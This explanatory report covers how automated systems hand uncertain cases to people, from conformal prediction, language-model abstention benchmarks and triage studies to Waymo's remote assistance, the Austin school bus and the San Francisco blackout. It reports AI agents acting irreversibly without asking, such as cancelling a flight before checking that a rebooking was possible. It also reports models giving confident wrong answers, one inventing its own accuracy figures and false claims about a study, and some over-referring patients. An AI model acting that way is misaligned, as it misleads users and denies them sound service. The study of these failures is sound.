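*Conformal prediction* uses a model's scores to produce a set of possible answers instead of one, with a statistical guarantee that the set contains the true answer at least, say, 90% of the time. Machcha and colleagues applied the method to medical exam questions, setting aside 30% of them for calibration.

With 99 calibration cases, the system subtracts the probability the model gave to the correct answer from 1 in each case, sorts the results, and finds the 90th smallest. If that result is 0.7, the prediction set for each new case contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives three possible diagnoses probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the set has one member, and the system can handle the case itself. If the probabilities are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the set has two members, and the system defers.

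The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its result is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. A worse model generally produces larger sets and more deferrals.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, including those the machine hands off. Suppose the machine keeps only the cases whose prediction set has one member, and these make up half the total. Every miss could fall in that half, so the machine could be wrong on 20% of the cases it keeps even though the method meets its 90% guarantee. The guarantee therefore does not limit selective risk, which is the error rate on the cases the machine keeps.

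The guarantee also fails when the cases in service differ from the calibration data, because the new result is no longer equally likely to fall at each place in the list. If a clinic calibrated its software in summer, by winter 30% of the true diagnoses might score above 0.7 instead of 10%. The sets would then contain the true diagnosis only 70% of the time. They would look the same as before, so the clinic would discover the drop only by checking recent cases against confirmed diagnoses. Recalibrating on those cases restores the guarantee until the patients change again.

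### Learning to defer

The signals so far describe only the machine, but the right choice also depends on q, the person's chance of error. *Learning to defer* accounts for both by training a router, the component that assigns each case to the machine or a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju cite Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) for this approach. The training data include the machine's answer, a person's answer and the truth. The router is penalized for the machine's error when it keeps a case, and for the person's error and time when it defers. Training reduces the total penalty, so the router learns which kinds of case people handle better.

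Suppose call-sorting software is wrong on 30% of calls in an unfamiliar dialect and 30% of calls over a bad line. Dispatchers are wrong on 5% of the dialect calls and 28% of the bad-line calls, and using their time counts as another 5 percentage points of error. A confidence threshold would treat both groups alike. A well-trained router would send the dialect calls to dispatchers, because 5 + 5 is less than 30, and leave the bad-line calls to the software, because 28 + 5 is more than 30.

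The router needs a record of people's answers on many cases, including cases the machine would normally handle itself. It learns the strengths of the people in that record, but they may have left since, or may do worse at four in the morning. People may also decide differently when they know the machine has passed them a case, as clinicians did when Jabbour and colleagues showed them a model that deferred.

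### Whether language models hold back when they should

Many services now use language models, which can decline to answer or ask for help without a separate detector, but early models did this poorly. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog of unknown weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their ordinary counterparts, sometimes giving a firm answer after reasoning that expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but then fail to decline it. The models in these early tests, such as GPT-4o and o1, have since been superseded.

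*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination to the way developers train and grade models. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that admits doubt, just as guessing helps a student in an exam where blanks score zero.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best result, with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67. This implies that about 12% were wrong and that the model declined or only partly answered about 9%, so when it did not give the right answer, it was more likely to be wrong than to hold back. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it did not get right, so current models can evidently hold back. However, a model can also get a low figure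 by declining too often, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a figure of 8%.

Agents that carry out tasks have a harder job, because the problem may appear only after they have started. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed three to five necessary details from each or made them unclear. Agents could ask a simulated person for the missing details. Within three attempts, four leading models completed 86% to 91% of the database tasks when they had full information, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask. The scoring was strict, since an agent that found four gaps out of five still failed the task, but the agents also asked too few useful questions. GPT-5.3-Codex uncovered only 14% of the gaps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the four, uncovered 61%.

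Liu and colleagues built pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one version and refuse or ask in the other. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pairs right. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, with 59.5% of pairs right. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act but only 59.1% of those where they should refuse or ask.

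Agents did best when they lacked a necessary tool, which a simple fixed rule could also catch, and worst when two pieces of evidence conflicted. When the problem emerged partway through a task, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen the warning sign. Agents were no more cautious when an action would change something than when they only had to report. In some runs, an agent cancelled a flight before finding that it could not make the new booking the user wanted, so refusing at that point would leave the user with neither flight.

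Training can help a model detect that it is unsure. Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized model to ask better questions, and the gains carried over between programming and database work. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training made a model uncertain on questions it had confidently got wrong. But the improvement may depend on information that is missing in service. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju withheld the accuracy figures from the model they had trained to weigh costs, it made up its own, and it chose correctly about 84% of the time, down from almost 100%.

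### Holding back in medicine

Machcha and colleagues prepared four versions of their medical exam questions, with or without the key facts and with or without an explicit option to abstain. Adding the option generally made models more uncertain and more likely to abstain, and had a much larger effect than removing the facts. A service should therefore give its model an explicit way to hand over to a human. But a model that responds more to the option than to missing facts is a weak judge of when to hand over.

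In emergency triage, a system must also judge when it has enough evidence to decide. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models nurse-patient conversations in five stages. At each stage, the model could assign an urgency level or wait for more. Three experienced clinicians did the same with 50 of the conversations. The researchers scored agreement with the correct level on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The clinicians scored at least 0.887. The best model scored 0.295, GPT-5.5 scored 0.280, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.215.

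Most models chose an urgency level a quarter or half of the way through the remaining conversation, while the clinicians tended to wait longer. Waiting would not have been enough, because when the researchers made the models give a level at every stage, later information improved their answers little or not at all. In the four models whose probabilities the researchers could read, the correct level became less probable as the conversation went on. The models could pick out the relevant symptoms but still judged urgency mainly from the patient's opening complaint. Their answers also agreed with one another more than with the correct answer, so comparing them would have revealed little of the problem. The conversations were simulated. The same models did much better when they received a completed patient record, scoring 0.592 to 0.701, so a hospital that tested its software only on completed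 records would miss this weakness.

A smaller comparison also suggests that models commit too readily. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a clinician deferred on 6 of 16 sampled cases, while the model deferred on 4 of all 60. One clinician and 16 cases are not much evidence. In one case, the model chose the officially correct triage level, but the clinician deferred, thinking the symptoms needed time to develop before anyone could choose.

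Models can also be too cautious. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), which covers primary care in Nigeria, includes 60 cases that needed same-day referral. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised 85% of them to immediate referral. When the test put most weight on emergencies, referring every patient immediately, without AI, had a lower expected loss than using any of the three models. When it put more weight on keeping the health system sustainable, the small model Llama 3.1 8B did best.

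An operator can tell a model which of these priorities applies. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) told models how bad a missed emergency is relative to a needless escalation, and the more capable ones adjusted their triage advice accordingly. If the operator leaves this out, the model uses its own weighting of the two errors.

### Hostile input

An attacker can manipulate the doubt signal to make the system wrongly unsure or wrongly confident. A fraudster who learns which words send a claim to an investigator can avoid them, and someone who alters a road sign may cause a passing car to misread it confidently. *Science of Safe AI* warns that much research on robustness uses narrow, artificial threats. Tests of image software, for example, often allow only small mathematical changes to an image, whereas real disturbances include rain, fog and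 deliberate changes to the scene. Tests of manipulative prompts rely on examples that people wrote by hand. A system that passes these tests may still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody thought to include.

An attacker may instead try to create false doubt, sending thousands of strange but harmless messages to use up the staff's time. This does not require fooling the model, which is following its own rules when it defers these messages. As the queue grows, the longer wait raises the threshold for deferral, and the machine starts to keep cases it would otherwise have passed on, so a system that fails to human can become one that fails to automation.

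Using several different signals makes it harder for an attacker to make the system falsely confident, since an input that inflates the model's confidence may still break a fixed rule or look unfamiliar. It can also make it easier to flood the system with deferrals, because every extra detector is another way to trigger one. Limiting deferrals from one source helps against floods, but on an emergency line it could also block a frightened person who keeps calling back.

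### The confident error

Even without an attacker, a system can be wrong and show little doubt. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that language models can give false answers with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. *HACK* (2025) found that between 9% and 43% of errors made despite correct knowledge were highly certain, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

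Newer models still make confident errors. Across the six models in Sánchez's harder test, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more under the original grading, and about 50% did under the provisional correction. Fable 5 also helped Sánchez draft the paper. Its draft combined accurate tables with three false claims about the study, and there was no obvious difference in tone between them.

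High confidence is still informative in some models. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2's near-maximum confidence ratings were within one percentage point of its actual accuracy and Claude 4.5 Opus's were within five, while those of many other models were far off. Better calibration makes confident errors rarer, but a threshold cannot catch the ones that remain, because it flags only cases where the model reports low confidence. Finding them requires a check that ignores the model's confidence, such as a review of randomly chosen cases. Fable 5 made nine errors among the 81 answers it rated 90 or above. To catch them by raising the cutoff above that group, an operator would have had to send people all 81 answers as well as the 37 rated lower, leaving the model with nothing to decide.

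## How control passes to a person, and why the person may get it wrong

When a system correctly flags a doubtful case, a person still has to resolve it. The handover has several steps, and a failure at any of them can make the warning useless.

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while its driver reads, and it detects roadworks it cannot handle. The car sounds an alarm (alert). The driver looks up (attention), sees that the lane is about to end and a lorry is alongside (understanding), chooses to brake instead of changing lanes (decision) and presses the pedal (action). Meanwhile, the car may keep its lane, slow down or switch off.

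If the driver needs one second to look up, four to understand the road, one to decide and one to act, the car must stay safe on its own for seven seconds. If it switches off as the alarm sounds, nobody is steering for most of that time. The same driver may do well with 30 seconds' notice but badly with three, so q, which stands for the person's chance of error in the cost rule, depends on the handover as well as the person.

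The driver in this example takes over control. In other services, the machine keeps control and only asks the person a question, which changes what can go wrong:

| | Taking over control | Answering a question |
|---|---|---|
| What the person receives | The whole task, until it ends or the machine resumes | One question |
| What the machine does next | Gives up some or all control | Carries on, using the answer |
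| What the person must understand | Everything needed to stay in control | Enough to answer correctly |
| Typical failure | The person acts too late or loses control | The machine acts on a wrong answer |

Robotaxi companies mostly use the second arrangement, known as remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey based on letters from seven companies, found that only Tesla also lets its remote workers drive a car, at up to 10 miles per hour. A remote driver needs a nearly live picture to drive safely. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no established limit on delay for remote assistance.

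### Taking over control

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people are often poorly prepared to take over. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which may be the hardest part. They also ask the operator to monitor the machine, although even a motivated person cannot monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it.

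When the machine fails, the operator needs an up-to-date picture of the process and manual skills that have faded from lack of use. Bainbridge observed that plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In an emergency, they may have to take over without that preparation.

Automation can also hide a developing fault, because an automatic controller compensates for the fault and keeps the readings normal until the controller reaches its limit. By the time the operator has to take over, the problem is already serious. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise on the job.

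Air France flight 447 had many of these problems. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its speed probes. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, the autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust control. The flight computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The captain was on a rest break, so two co-pilots had to fly by hand, at night, with conflicting speed readings.

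An alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected, but the pilots had no advance warning. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, so holding the pitch and engine power steady would probably have kept the aircraft safe. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

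The crew never identified the stall, even though a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The warning then became misleading, because the computers treated very low speed readings as invalid and silenced it while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the data became valid and the warning came back. Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly manually or handle unreliable speed readings at high altitude.

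The autopilot disconnected for good reason, since its speed readings were unreliable. But the crew received the same faulty readings and had to interpret them without preparation. The aircraft failed to human as its designers intended, but it did so when the crew was unlikely to do well.

In a conditionally automated car, the driver may look away but must take over on request. Experiments show how long the early steps of this handover take. Most use simulators and measure the time between the request and the driver's first braking or steering. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019) and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. A car travelling at 120 kilometres per hour covers about 90 metres in that time. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a device such as a phone.

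The average time drivers take to resume control does not show how long the slowest drivers take. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The slowest drivers would probably have hurried if they had seen a hazard, but a manufacturer that designs its warning for the average driver will still give many drivers too little time.

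A driver who responds quickly may still respond poorly. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds acted sooner but generally less well. In *Transition to manual*, a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after resuming control. A driver who takes over in 2.7 seconds has therefore started to act, but may not yet understand the road or have full control of the car.

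### How Waymo's remote assistance works

When the software driving a Waymo robotaxi needs help with a situation, it sends a specific request to a person the company calls a remote assistance agent. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that agents don't continuously watch any vehicle. The agent replies with advice, which the software can use or reject, and the software does the driving throughout.

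A message typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, and about 250 milliseconds if the agent is abroad. Those figures leave out the time the agent needs to look at the scene, understand it and reply, which is likely to be much longer.

Waymo rejects a comparison between its agents and aircraft dispatchers, because dispatchers follow a flight for its whole journey. The agents have a narrower job, but they come to each request without having seen what led up to it. If a bus had just stopped for children, a passenger already in the car might know, but an agent would have to learn it from whatever arrives with the request.

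Some of Waymo's remote agents do more than answer questions. A specialised US team coordinates with emergency services and handles the aftermath of collisions. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some US staff can also prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, though as of February 2026 they had done so only in training.

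### The Austin school bus

One wrong answer from a person can undo an automated system's correct decision to stop and ask. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the clearest public example, from Austin, Texas.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider, so Texas law required drivers on both sides to stop. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road. The bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms (the folding signs on the driver's side) were extended.

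An empty Waymo car, approaching from the opposite direction in the left eastbound through lane, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, this time in the right eastbound lane, before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind the Waymo did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, and none of them hit anyone.

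Most of the handover worked. The car's software registered uncertainty, and the car stopped before requesting help and stayed stopped until it received a reply. An agent noticed the request and replied, but misunderstood the situation, made the wrong decision or entered the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet explained which.

Markey's office asks whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered an outdated picture. The lack of a US licence seems an unlikely explanation, because the agent was in Michigan and the office's concern about licences was with Waymo's overseas staff. A typical transmission delay would not explain the agent's answer, since the stop arms were still out when the car passed, though a longer interruption might.

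The wording of the question may have contributed, because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that the vehicle was something else or that the signals were off. Separate questions would have made a mistake about either one easier to detect. The other traffic may also have misled the agent, if the agent could see it, because cars driving past a bus suggest that its signals are off. Five human drivers passed this bus, so putting a person in charge of each car would not have guaranteed a better result.

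The mistaken "No" sent the car past a bus that was loading children, whereas a mistaken "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting a little longer. A system could therefore accept "Yes" from one agent but require a second agent, or a fresh check of the stop arms, before acting on "No". Waymo has assured Markey that its cars can reject an agent's suggestion, but this car acted on the answer.

Waymo had already recalled its software over a different failure involving school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped for a bus moved off again because the software had determined that they might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The problem appeared after an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025. The software made the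 wrong decision itself in those cases, whereas in January it had referred the question to a person. Correcting the software's own decisions would not necessarily prevent a car from acting on a person's wrong answer.

The NTSB added another incident, from 25 March 2026, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, began examining whether the correction had worked in 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the correction. Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six, but those totals don't show how many followed a remote agent's answer. Waymo says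 it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

The cause of the January incident therefore remains unknown. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Koopman also notes that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and that Waymo refused. Stopping during those hours would have removed the need for either the software or an agent to judge the signals correctly.

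### When the machine's opinion misleads the person

When a machine hands a case to a person, it often includes its assessment. If the assessment is wrong, it can make the person less accurate than someone who never saw it.

Morey, Rayo and Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. They published the study in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 and described it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the rest.

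In one of the four conditions, participants had no AI help. In the others, they saw the AI's predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, its notes highlighting relevant data, or both. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), every condition also displayed the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, so participants always had evidence to check the AI against.

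Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants could tell emergencies from other cases on their own. Suppose people without AI rate emergencies three points higher than other cases, on average. A 60% improvement would widen that gap to 4.8 points, and a 100% decline would remove it. A 120% decline would reverse it, so people would worry slightly more about the patients who were not in danger.

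The algorithm did badly on some cases that participants found easy without it, and participants who saw its misleading predictions tended to get those cases wrong too. Adding notes to the prediction made little difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed the effect of the notes.

Most of the participants were students reviewing old cases, so the size of the effect might differ among experienced nurses at a bedside. But the result is a particular problem for deferral, because if software hands a case to a person when its confidence is low and still displays its best guess, the person sees the guess in the cases where it is most likely to be wrong.

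Hiding the AI's guess helps only partly. When Jabbour and colleagues withheld a system's wrong predictions and told clinicians that it was deferring, the clinicians' accuracy was 55%. Their accuracy was 50% when they saw those predictions and 62% without AI.

People may also pay less attention when a machine is usually right. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed job applications with AI of different quality. Those with visibly imperfect AI spent longer on each application and checked the AI's claims, while those with better AI worked faster and delegated more. Dell'Acqua does not recommend using worse AI. But when a company improves its software, staff may become less careful with the remaining errors, which is one reason to measure q again after every major update.

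### Loss of skill

A person who lets the machine do the work may also become worse at doing it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced the tool and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors to the tool at random, so other changes at the clinics may explain some of the fall.

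Beginners may also never acquire the skill. In Scientific American, Crowston, who studies how software developers learn, describes people who perform well with AI by "borrowing skills" that they are not developing themselves. Such a person may seem qualified to take over until the AI fails.

This outcome is not inevitable and seems to depend on how people use the AI. In *Tool and Trainer* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people who had AI help only during training and then worked without it were about 3 percentage points more accurate than people who never had AI. People who had AI help only while doing the task gained about 8 points, but they still had the AI when their accuracy was measured. The smaller gain is more relevant to a service that needs people to cope during an outage. Neither figure measures how well skills last over years of routine use.

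### What improves a handover

Early warning has the best support, at least in cars. Drivers given seven seconds' warning generally did better than those given five, and a system that can predict trouble can give more warning. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes a method by Li and colleagues for controllers in settings such as aircraft and cars. Before operation, software works out a sequence of events that could force the controller to break one of its guarantees. During operation, the controller checks whether events are following that sequence and calls the operator while failure is still at least a set number of steps away. If events depart from the sequence, it doesn't need to call. Avoiding unnecessary calls saves operators' time and may make them less likely to ignore the system.

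How early a machine warns a person should depend on how much time the person needs, not just on when the machine detects a problem. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from standards, technical reports and research papers. One, from the US Federal Aviation Administration, calls for early warnings based on estimates of the time a user needs to adjust. Another, from US federal regulations, requires warnings to reach at least two senses. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster to sounds or vibrations than to a visual request alone, which gives some support to the second requirement.

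Context should help the person understand the case, but the evidence is mixed. Mavridou and colleagues argue that a failing robot should report the type and severity of the error, instead of a generic failure, so that the operator can choose a suitable response. The crew of flight 447 might have benefited from a plain message that the speed readings were unreliable and that the aircraft could keep its current pitch and power. In the Ohio State study, however, extra information did little to counter a misleading prediction. A useful handover probably needs a few relevant facts, such as what the machine detected, what it has already done and how much time remains.

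A neutral question gives the person less reason to adopt the machine's mistake. An example is "Are the red lights flashing?", with no mention that the software classified them as off. The Ohio State results and those of Jabbour and colleagues support withholding a doubtful prediction, although neither experiment compared question wordings. Even a notice that the machine has no answer can influence people, as when clinicians withheld needed treatment after seeing one. An operator should therefore test the exact message that staff will see, including the reply buttons.

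Practice seems to speed up takeovers, as Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster if they had already experienced one in the same experiment. It is less clear that experience improves judgement. Jabbour and colleagues found that when the AI deferred, undertreatment rose among clinicians who had not used AI in practice but not among those who had, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Morey, Rayo and Woods, by contrast, write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

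Practice should include cases where the machine is wrong or gives no useful advice. Training that covers only smooth handovers teaches people how to use the controls, but it may also teach them to trust the machine. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Markey that its remote specialists complete coursework, shadowing, assisted practice and skill assessments, but it did not provide results showing how much this training reduces their errors.

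### If the transfer fails

Sometimes nobody answers a machine's request for help, or the person who answers cannot take control. Mavridou and colleagues found ten requirements about preserving a safe state. They conclude that if a robot with degraded performance cannot transfer control to a human, it must act to remain safe and alert the operator to its condition and to the transfer. Engineers have to build in this behavior before the machine can safely depend on a person, because a request for help does not make the situation safer.

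If a remote specialist does not respond for any reason, an Aurora truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Several robotaxi companies told Markey that their cars reach a minimal risk condition if they lose contact with remote staff. Markey's office points out that this assumes the car can get there without the guidance it has just requested. A car that asks for help because it cannot find a clear path may be unable to find one to the roadside either, so it should ask while it still has somewhere safe to stop.

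A transfer can also fail when the person and the system each leave control to the other. A driver may rest a hand on the wheel without intending to steer, and the car may treat this as a takeover and stop steering. One requirement that Mavridou and colleagues collected is that systems indicate whether the human or the machine is expected to perform an operation at a given time. The car could keep steering until the driver has clearly accepted control, and show plainly when it has stopped.

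The same caution should apply when a machine leaves a safe state. One international standard for industrial robots requires a deliberate restart from outside the shared workspace after a detected failure, so a robot cannot resume just because the fault signal has cleared. The Waymo car in Austin was already stationary when it sent its question to an agent, and the agent's one-word answer started it moving again. A rule for unanswered requests would not have kept it stopped, because the agent had answered. The car also needed a rule to stay where it was if the answer conflicted with evidence that the stop arms were out.

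## When more cases arrive than people can answer

A car that stops safely and sends a clear request for help still needs someone free to answer it. Operators usually staff for an ordinary day, when requests come from different places for unrelated reasons, such as a delivery van blocking a lane in one city and a misplaced traffic cone in another. But a power cut, a flood or a software fault can make hundreds of cars request help at once.

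### Why a small team is usually enough

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. The company told Senator Markey in a letter that it sets staffing based on past requests by city and time of day, along with forecasts of trips and mileage. The agents work as a shared pool. Each one takes a request, usually deals with it in seconds, and is then free to take another.

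Pooling works because unrelated requests largely even out. Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs help once every half hour on average, or 100 requests a minute in total. The number in any one minute will typically differ from the average by about ten, the square root of the average, and fewer than one minute in 500 will bring more than 130 requests. A team that can answer 140 a minute would hardly ever fall behind. Thirty cars needing help at the same rate would send one request a minute on average, but about one minute in twelve would bring three or more. Larger fleets therefore need fewer agents per car.

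Better software further reduces the number of agents per car. Waymo told Markey that its cars now make fewer requests per mile and that staffing will change accordingly. This makes sense for scattered requests, but the size of a surge depends on how many cars have the same problem at once. If a fleet doubles and each car makes half as many requests, the routine workload stays the same, and the number of agents may too. A blackout could then produce twice as many requests for the same team, unless the software has also become better at handling traffic lights that have lost power.

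Shared causes can be hard to list in advance. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes how traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars, some of which ran out of power and needed towing. In Wuhan, China, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze at once on 31 March 2026, and Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that local police blamed a "system failure". Waymo spreads its agents over four centres in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If one centre goes down, the others take its work, but this doesn't help with a surge in requests.

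### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The utility said the main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, affecting about 130,000 customers (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the reply.

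This worked for several hours. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals early in the outage. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal. Replies slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and had its cars park or return to their depots. It had already begun recalling cars at about 3 p.m. because some of its own facilities had lost power.

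Waymo managers told a city hearing in March 2026 that they did not cancel trips immediately because company protocol was to get riders safely to their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. PG&E's estimates of when power would return had also proved too optimistic.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes this as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. But only 829 Waymo cars operated in the area during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

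More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve. Waymo reports 62 retrievals by its roadside staff or tow trucks and two by first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). But city records suggest that first responders moved cars in at least four incidents.

A few of the stops caused most of the known harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes what the city's emergency services recorded. A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building near Grant Avenue. Firefighters had to move a third at the substation fire before more crews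 could get in. Stationary Waymo cars also blocked public transit vehicles in seven incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes.

Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold, including one call that lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already busy, with 3,978 emergency calls that day against an average of 2,785. The hotline was the city's way of reporting stuck cars, and SFCTA reports that Waymo blamed its delays on the same surge in remote assistance requests that had left the cars stuck. The mayor eventually contacted the company's executives directly.

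SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency cautions that city staff did not create these records to evaluate robotaxis, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. The records probably also miss some incidents, because staff put emergency work before paperwork.

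### How a queue gets out of hand

The following calculation is only an illustration. It uses Waymo's February 2026 figure of 70 agents, not its staffing during the blackout, and assumes that each request takes an agent 30 seconds.

Seventy agents working at that rate answer 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars send requests at once, the last one waits about seven minutes, and it may have to send another at the next dark intersection.

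Suppose every crossing needs a reply and the intersections are a minute's drive apart. The team can release 140 cars a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets a turn about once every 7.1 minutes. It spends one minute driving and about six waiting. A trip through ten dark intersections would take more than an hour.

The wait depends heavily on how often the cars request a reply. If they need one at only one intersection in five, each wait falls to about two minutes. At one in eight, the cars send at most 125 requests a minute, fewer than the team can answer, so no lasting queue forms.

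All these figures assume the agents have nothing else to do. If cars in other cities are still sending 100 requests a minute, the team can reduce the backlog by only 40 a minute. The first 1,000 requests then take 25 minutes to clear, and a fire in San Francisco may delay help for a passenger in Phoenix.

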